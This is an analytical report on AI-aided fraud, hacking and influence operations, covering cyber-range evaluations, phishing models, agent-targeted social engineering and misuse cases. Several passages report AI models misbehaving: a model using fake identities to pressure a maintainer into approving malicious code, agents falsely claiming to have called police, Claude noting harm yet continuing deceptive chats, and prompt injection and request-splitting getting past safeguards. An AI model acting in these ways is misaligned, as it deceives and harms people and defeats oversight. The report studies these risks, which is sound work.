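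Email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, even though models could already write good phishing emails by then. The share could have fallen because other methods grew faster, so the drop doesn't show that phishing emails had become less effective.

Verizon, the American telecoms company, collects breach data from many organisations. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026) reports that software flaws were the first way in for 31% of breaches, up from 20% in the previous edition. Abuse of passwords and other credentials was the first recorded step in 13%, according to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), but the password-software company Passwork notes that it appears at some point in 39% of the breaches.

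These figures mostly describe human attackers using older tools. Verizon's data predate the latest frontier models, and its researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow repairs than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Google does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It also says that the "vast majority" of successful intrusions stem from human and systemic failures, but this category is much wider than deception and would include an administrator forgetting to update a server.

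### Where the tests begin

AISI explained in an earlier report that its ranges begin "at the point of initial network access". One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Eight months later, two OpenAI models solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The models had to obtain the stored password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account on the research network. They received only this objective, and they worked out new techniques and built their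 own tools to achieve it.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be remarkable for a network that experts had tried to secure.

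The models had no login credentials but started with better access than AISI had intended. A configuration error let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Even without this error, the models would have had no one to deceive, because the range has no real users and AISI had switched off internet access.

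AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. It warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But it also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

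Zero Energy runs entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud login services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. The range therefore leaves out the kind of system where, in Mandiant's cases, attackers most often got in by deceiving someone. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside it. The outside start will test entry through software, but not through people unless AISI also adds someone to deceive.

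Other evaluations have a similar emphasis. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. These covered attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and avoiding detection. In separate tests on real software and hardware, its success rate on the "hard" tasks was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold doesn't mention deceiving employees either, though the new attack strategies it refers to could include that.

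AISI studies deception separately from its ranges. It lists one project on how models could assist with fraud and cybercrime and several on how they influence people. A high score in one of these studies and a solved range don't together show that a model can carry out the whole attack. A model might write a convincing message and know how to move through a network, yet fail to choose the right employee or wait too long to use a stolen login. Models may also try to deceive people without being asked. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test with internet access in which a model used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but he refused.

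### From capability to risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that cyber evaluations have a more basic limitation, which is that they cover only part of a risk assessment. A risk assessment should identify what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. A benchmark shows one thing an attacker could do with a model and roughly how reliably the model would do it, but it can't show whether attackers would want to use the model that way or what damage would follow.

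Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect criminals to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise, or gets past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in. Phishing emails written by a model seem to meet all the conditions for adoption. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away web addresses.

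This suggests that criminals were short of web addresses rather than well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, testing how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong skill.

The evidence on phishing was never conclusive, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recognise, because adoption could have been gradual. The number of reported attacks is also a poor measure of how often they work, and Verizon's latest report found that phishing was succeeding more often. Herley's argument depends on scammers having limited time for conversation, which forces them to discard sceptical people early. A scammer whose model can talk to everybody has less reason to put those people off.

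In their critique of cyber evaluations, Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own evaluation, using 100 questions that an attacker might put to a chatbot. The models were usually willing to answer but only moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the risk of this use to be moderate. None of the questions concerned initial access, the stage where an attacker first gets into a system, although the ATT&CK catalogue has more than 90 techniques for it.

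The paper's account of what models can do is out of date. It described chatbots that answered technical questions with moderate accuracy, but the Astra models have since carried out a long intrusion on their own. Its observation that few attackers had adopted AI is also out of date. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and together those accounts had used the company's models at every stage of an attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

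Neither figure gives the share of all attackers who use AI, and victims may have become better at recognising its use. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that criminals have no practical use for these models.

The argument about method has held up better. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy result is not a measure of uplift. The $168 price of a run would attract criminals, but it does not include getting past the model's safeguards, finding a way into a real network or avoiding its security team.

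### When persuasive skill makes a difference

Starting a test inside the network is a reasonable shortcut if the attacker was almost certain to get in anyway. The chance of getting in depends on how many people the attacker can approach.

Suppose each employee independently has a 10% chance of falling for a message, about the click rate for personalised AI emails in the German university trial. The chance that all 30 employees of a company resist is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the attacker has a 96% chance of fooling at least one. If only five people have the access the attacker wants, that chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

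If a more persuasive model doubles each employee's probability of being tricked to 0.20, the attacker's chance of tricking at least one rises from 96% to over 99% with 30 targets, but from 41% to 67% with five. Persuasive skill, like the quality of phishing emails, matters most against a few well-guarded targets.

The calculation assumes that employees respond independently, which is rarely true. A spam filter that stops one copy of an email will probably stop them all. Employees who took the same training may share blind spots. One suspicious employee can also warn everyone else, which changes the conclusion as well as the numbers.

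Suppose the attacker contacts employees one at a time. Each falls for the message with probability 0.10, reports it with probability 0.20 and otherwise ignores it. The first report leads the security team to block the attacker completely. The attacker now succeeds only if somebody falls for the message before anybody reports it. With *n* employees, the probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) × (1 − 0.7^*n*), which never exceeds one third.

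| Chance that each employee falls for it | 30 people, independent | 5 people, independent | 30 people, first report ends the attack | 5 people, first report ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96% | 41% | 33% | 28% |
| 0.20 | over 99% | 67% | 50% | 46% |

When employees are good at reporting suspicious messages, the number of employees hardly affects the attacker's chance of success, and persuasive skill makes a substantial difference even against a large organisation. If the more persuasive message also looked less suspicious, so that each employee's chance of reporting it fell to 0.10, the attacker would succeed against 30 people 67% of the time. A click rate alone would not measure this effect, because it doesn't count the people who report the message.

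An attack's overall chance of success is the chance of tricking an employee multiplied by the chance of completing the rest of the attack. For the five-person target without reporting, if a model completes one intrusion in ten once it is inside, doubling its persuasive success raises its overall chance from about 4% to 7%. If the model always completes the intrusion, the same improvement raises its overall chance from 41% to 67%. Progress on cyber ranges can therefore make persuasive skill more valuable to an attacker.

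Better hacking can also make persuasion unnecessary. If the model already had a 90% chance of getting in through a software flaw, adding the less persuasive message would raise its chance of entry to 94%, and the more persuasive one would raise it to 97%. Which effect is larger probably depends on the target. A company with many neglected servers on the internet has more to fear from better hacking, while one that keeps its data with a well-maintained cloud provider has more reason to worry about a caller who can talk the help desk into a password reset.

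### When the target is an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents read their email or spend their money, so attackers can try to deceive the agents too. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 tasks in simulated payment, shopping, work and other apps. One model played an attacker who pretended to be someone the user trusted, and another acted as the user's agent. The attacker typically began with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and worked up to a larger one, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery. An attack succeeded if the agent lost money or gave away sensitive information.

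On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and 84.3% of the time against a small open model. On the English tasks, which the researchers did not give to GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The agents rarely checked the attacker's story. The most careful one on the Chinese tasks, DeepSeek-v4, checked 31.6% of the points it could have checked and still fell for 75% of the attacks. In a quarter of the tasks, though, the attacker's accomplices controlled the channels used for checking. Agents sometimes claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police, when they had not.

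A safety instruction cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when the attacker also used prompt injection, which here meant inserting direct commands to the agent into the conversation, the rate was 45% even with the instruction. A defence that works against lies alone may therefore be weak against lies combined with technical attacks.

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave email agents single messages and recorded what the agents chose to do. Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections. A model then repeatedly revised its instructions for writing phishing emails, using each agent's responses as feedback. Four of the six agents did much worse against the resulting emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did well. Nine other agents received emails written with a general version of these instructions. Four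 of them detected fewer than 10% of these emails and complied with more than 45%.

The most effective emails tended to present the harmful request as part of work already under way, for example by asking for a missing password after friendly remarks about a project. When the researchers instead used appeals to authority and urgency, the two agents they tested caught every email. The hospital caller relied on those same appeals, so a trick that works on a tired technician may fail on an agent, and vice versa. The batches of emails were small, and the researchers scored the agents' choices and draft replies without carrying out any actions.

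Agents also make the independence assumption less realistic. If 30 employees use the same email agent, a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive many of the others, so the attacker faces something closer to one target than to 30. The attacker can also test messages on the same model until one works, which would be much harder with a help-desk technician.

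## What harm from AI-aided deception has been observed so far?

Deception causes most of the losses that Americans report to the FBI, but only about 4% of all reported losses have a recorded link to AI. Companies that investigate misuse of their models have found a dating scam that reached at least 25,000 people, influence operations that mostly reached few real readers, and hackers who broke into many organisations. The hacking cases are the best documented, partly because a company can see its model carry out an intrusion but not a victim sending money.

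### Fraud losses and the part linked to AI

According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints from the public in 2025. Losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before, and fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that. Among types of fraud, fake investments caused the largest losses, followed by business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to divert a payment.

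The FBI groups five other crimes as "cyber threats": data breaches, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and the hijacking of phone numbers. Reported losses from fraud were about 34 times the $518 million reported for these crimes. The real gap is probably smaller, because the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no loss. Some email fraud also begins with a break-in to somebody's mailbox.

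For 2025 the FBI also published figures for complaints that contain AI-related information. There were 22,364 of them.

| Crime | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
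| Posing as government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| The five "cyber threats" | $518 million | $6 million | 1.2% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These AI figures depend heavily on what victims noticed. A victim may realise that a voice was cloned, but nobody can tell from a fluent text message whether a person or a model wrote it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the $893 million a floor. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

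Counts based on the label could also be too high. Victims of a fake trading platform might mention AI because the platform claimed to use it, or because they wrongly suspected a human scammer was a chatbot. Even a correct label doesn't show that AI caused the loss, since the victim might also have fallen for a scam that didn't use AI.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference arises because investment fraud, which tends to involve large losses, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Excluding investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. The figures are therefore little evidence that AI makes an individual fraud more costly, and they can't show whether it lets criminals commit more frauds.

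In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), which reports figures from the banking trade body UK Finance. Losses from payments that criminals tricked victims into making rose 19% to £576.4 million. Losses from unauthorised payments fell 5% to £703.4 million.

UK Finance (2026) blames the surge in authorised fraud partly on criminals who use AI to "industrialise operations". The figures are consistent with that, but also with a simpler explanation, that better card security pushed criminals towards deceiving customers. The figures sort losses by who made the payment, so they don't show whether criminals used a model to write their messages.

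### What AI supplied to fraudsters

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret payment. The employee suspected phishing until joining a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, and the employee transferred about $25 million.

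The deepfakes let the criminals pass the check that a sceptical employee would naturally make, which was to see and hear the person asking. A chatbot could not have done this, so tests of written persuasion reveal little about such a crime. The sum is nearly as large as the $30 million in losses from all business email compromise in 2025 that the FBI linked to AI. Either payments this large were rare in the United States that year, or victims did not report them or did not recognise the AI.

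A scam that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait" used AI for more routine work. The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", such as a VIP card or a hotel deposit, ending with the largest payment, which they called "the kill".

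ChatGPT translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also wrote daily reports that listed each victim and how much the group hoped to take from him at the end of the scam. The criminals already knew how to run a romance scam, and they used the model for translation, reception and office work. From what the scammers typed, OpenAI infers that they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason the scam found victims.

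In another Cambodian case in the same report, scammers posed as American lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Translation was again the most common use of ChatGPT, but the scammers also asked it for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer, and had it produce a fake bar association card. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar uses by networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

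Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can replace large numbers of scam workers. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting after using up a quota.

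Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. A worker who sent one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed around 350 workers every day to handle the same volume.

The studio still hired real people for tasks that Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following users on social media, because these convinced doubters that the apps were genuine. Its software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much money users lost. The harm to each user may often have been small, since the studio was selling conversation under false pretences and Anthropic describes no attempt to take anyone's savings.

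### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That total combines scams, influence operations and other abuse. Below are breakdowns of two of the larger reports from 2026.

| Report | Fraud | Influence operations | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
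| OpenAI, February 2026 | 2 cases | 4 cases | None | 1 case of suspicious emails to American officials and analysts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 1 case | 9 cases | 5 main cases | Surveillance, weapons, biology and the copying of models |

These counts don't measure each kind's share of all misuse. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. An ordinary scammer's request for a better-worded text message is neither notable nor novel, so fraud could be the most common of the three and still fill the fewest pages. Companies also have a reason to write about foreign propaganda, because governments and researchers take a particular interest in it.

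Each company sees only its own users. OpenAI notes that criminals combine models from several companies with ordinary websites and social media accounts. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to generate pictures. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer would appear in neither company's report.

### How far influence operations reached

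Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how widely a campaign has spread. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category Six is the highest. One operation was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

The Category Four operation ran through a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operative used Claude to write scripts and posts that praised Russia and attacked France. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. The station broadcast the content daily on FM. But the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the station in 2017, so Claude saved labour at an outlet that already had listeners.

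Operators without an audience did much worse. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and had more than 250 fake accounts comment on them. Most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little visible response from real readers. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, but the campaign apparently reached no real people.

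OpenAI found the same pattern in a Russian-linked operation. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. It also describes a more elaborate Russian-linked campaign, which included a website of copied academic work and an invented index of national "sovereignty". That campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

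This supports the argument from the persuasion experiments that getting people's attention is harder than changing their minds. But Anthropic often finds an operation while its content is still being produced, and it stopped the French network before that network could build an audience. Some campaigns may have reached few people because the company interrupted them. Anthropic also can't track content once it leaves the platform, so it relies on public sources and other companies to find out who saw it.

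Reach is a poor measure of operations that target a few chosen people. A group aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The operation rated only Category Two. In a case that Anthropic classifies as surveillance, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

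Both cases are more like the hospital call than like propaganda, and a few successes could put lives at risk. Anthropic does not report whether any contact changed his mind or any recruit agreed to inform.

Another operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about the result. Anthropic includes testimony delivered in a live session in its list of trends, but writes in its account of the case that it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. Whether it did matters because an operation of this kind targets a small group of officials and does not need a popular following.

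### AI-aided intrusions

The record of AI-aided hacking grew quickly over about a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, and a large extortion operation run with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The extortion operation targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

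That November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the technical work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers set the goals while the model scanned systems, exploited a flaw, stole login credentials and used them to move through the network. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Humans directed the final step, downloading the stolen data.

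By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among criminals, activists and another state's spies. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, one of the groups behind the voice phishing in Mandiant's cloud cases, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One French-speaking activist attacked 42 political and related organisations and broke into at least 14 of them, then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

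These attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen credentials, unpatched systems and phishing. The hackers gained speed and the ability to attack many victims at once. Anthropic treats this as uplift, although it had no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI.

Several intrusions involved deception, so a count that separates fraud from hacking will miss some of it. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian intelligence used Claude to register web addresses, send phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. The group also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi so that guests saw fake prompts that led them to install malicious software. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel method in July 2026, so this is one of the few cases with evidence from more than one company. Anthropic's report doesn't show whether the emails sent with Claude fooled people more often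 than the group's earlier ones.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) adds that the group had found the first criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had seen no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025).

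Among the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, the share that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Recorded phishing activity fell by 8.6%, while searches for user accounts inside a target's systems rose by 8.9%. This suggests that hackers were using models less to prepare attacks and more to carry them out. But Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Over the whole year, only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network.

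Counts of newly recorded software flaws are a poor measure of harm from AI-aided hacking. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of these flaws, and defenders report many of them so that they can be fixed. A rising count would still matter if attackers kept exploiting the same share, because they would then be exploiting more flaws.

The evidence for AI-aided hacking is stronger than for fraud in the companies' reports but much weaker in the FBI's, where only $6 million of "cyber threat" losses are linked to AI. Companies and victims see different parts of a crime. When Claude ran an intrusion, Anthropic could see the commands and the stolen data, but the victim saw only a break-in and had little way of knowing that a model was responsible. In a romance scam, the company sees some of the messages but not the payment, which goes through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. Stolen identity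 records and military emails also have no obvious price, so they add little to dollar totals.

### Why more harm isn't visible

Safeguards have stopped some attempts, but often only on one company's model. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the operation had gone ahead without its help. An Iranian user building phishing pages and spyware had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

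The dating-app studio's instructions also looked harmless, like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of these exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued.

Slow adoption is another possible reason. Former scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than a model, but the dating apps show that at least one business had since found it worthwhile to automate most of the chatting. The record also lags behind the technology. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos.

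Manipulative AI may also be less dangerous than people feared. The influence operations are the best evidence for this, since producing text cheaply did not bring them readers. The argument is weaker for fraud, because scammers were already stealing billions without AI. If a scam centre replaced its staff with a model and deceived the same number of people, its profits would rise but the FBI's totals would not change. The harm would grow only if the owners used the savings to approach more victims.

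The FBI's figures for 2026 will allow the first year-on-year comparison of AI-related complaints, but the number could rise just because more victims think to mention AI. Records seized from a scam centre would be more useful if they showed how many people it approached, and how much money it took from them, before and after it started using a model.

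## Is manipulation dangerous enough for a threshold of its own?

Cyber offence meets every criterion OpenAI uses to decide which dangers need a threshold. Manipulation meets only some of them, depending on the threat. Deceiving staff to break into a computer system qualifies about as easily as hacking does. Fraud falls short mainly because its harm comes from many separate crimes, and mass influence mainly because nobody has shown that a more persuasive model would do enough damage. Influence over one powerful person is the hardest threat to judge because researchers have barely studied it.

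### OpenAI's five tests

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for dangers that pass all of these tests:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
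- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI never published an assessment of persuasion against each of its criteria. It wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", in a sentence that refers to its definition of severe harm. The criteria may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fits the systems it is building.

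### Is there a plausible path to severe harm?

Cyber offence has a clear path to severe harm. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI worries that one attacker could use a model at that level to hack military or industrial systems. Deceiving staff can lead to the same harm, because a caller who persuades them to give her access to a network can do whatever a hacker could do there.

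Fraud causes harm even more directly, since the victim's payment is the harm. The only doubt is whether total losses could ever be large enough to justify a separate threshold.

The sceptics' best arguments concern mass influence. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026) argues that fears about AI and politics probably outstrip reality. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however much AI they use, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, which summarises a review of the 2024 elections, adds that campaigns struggle to reach the audiences they want and that tailoring messages with AI has had limited effect. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* says more bluntly that the scenario in which persuasive AI skews an election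 "isn't even close".

Although Hackenburg and colleagues found that models out-persuade experts, they note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A campaign would therefore usually gain more from a bigger audience than from more persuasive content.

But these arguments are about electorates, and they have little bearing on a minister who chats every evening with someone he believes is a retired diplomat. An attacker in that position doesn't need to find an audience. Bengio and colleagues report that people who interact with AI for longer, and in more personal ways, seem more likely to find its output persuasive. They also note that hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day, so whoever controls a popular chatbot already has the audience that a propagandist lacks. The eight-week experiment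 with a covertly biased chatbot moved opinion by about one percentage point, which suggests that such an audience is less useful than it sounds, at least for changing views on a single economic policy.

Transformer itself worries that AI will slowly erode trust in institutions. If that is right, a persuasion threshold would miss the main political danger, because people can lose trust in what they read without a model persuading them of anything.

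### Can anyone measure it?

Cyber ability produces countable results. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Testers can establish whether an exploit works, and the result doesn't vary by country.

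A change of mind is much harder to measure. Google DeepMind (2026) calls testing for harmful manipulation "inherently difficult", because it means measuring subtle changes in thought and action that vary with topic, culture and context. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune defended OpenAI on similar grounds. He thought that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack.

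The difficulty of measuring manipulation didn't stop Google from running nine studies with more than 10,000 people. But OpenAI sets a stricter test, requiring an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and a volunteer moving an imaginary £1,000 between funds is very different from a national catastrophe. Trials of the other threats can measure outcomes closer to the real harm, such as whether an employee gives up a password, which is exactly what a real attacker wants, or whether a target agrees to pay.

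OpenAI tracks other dangers even though their thresholds are imprecise too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, describes companies' thresholds as largely qualitative. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, calls the "High" cyber threshold "pretty vague" and points out that the biological one doesn't say whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is easier to picture than the "country-wide change agent" of the old persuasion scale, but it is also qualitative.

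OpenAI had also managed to grade persuasion until then, and its recent models had already reached "medium" when it stopped, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). But the tests behind those grades were weak, so the grades were poor evidence of how persuasive the models were.

It is much easier to measure whether a model will try to persuade people of something terrible. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for things like joining extremist groups or abusing children. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any trick to get round its safeguards. The test doesn't satisfy OpenAI's criterion, which concerns ability. But the result suggests that a threshold isn't what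 makes a model safe, since Google had a manipulation threshold at the time and OpenAI did not. Google had judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, so the threshold gave the company no reason to add safeguards.

### Is any of it new?

If "net new" meant never done before, few manipulation or hacking threats would qualify. Criminals shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021 without a frontier model. Russia ran offices full of people with fake social media accounts well before that, and spies have been befriending officials for centuries.

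Under OpenAI's looser wording, an outcome is new if nobody could have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Cyber offence qualifies because a small gang could not have found hundreds of unknown flaws in 2021, although a large intelligence service might have. Fraud qualifies because a swindler in 2021 would have had to hire the hundreds of workers whom Claude replaced at the dating-app studio. Influence operations also qualify on cost, though the saving matters little if nobody reads the posts. An operator who cultivates several hundred officials at once would also be new.

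The looser reading is a problem because almost anything that saves labour would count as new. But OpenAI can't easily adopt a stricter one, because one of its reasons for the "High" cyber threshold is that models could greatly increase the number of attacks of existing kinds.

### How much damage counts as severe?

OpenAI sets two minimum levels of damage, one in its voluntary framework and one in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law.

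| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Over what | Not specified | A single incident |

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the voluntary floor is at least 200 times as high as the legal one. OpenAI explains that it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The legal floor is also less rigid than it looks, because OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", which makes them examples of severe harm rather than a complete definition.

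Hacking could reach either floor. An attack that shut down a power grid for a long time in winter could kill thousands, and malware that spread through a widely used program could do damage on the scale of a natural disaster. Deceiving staff could lead to the same harm when it opens the way to such an attack.

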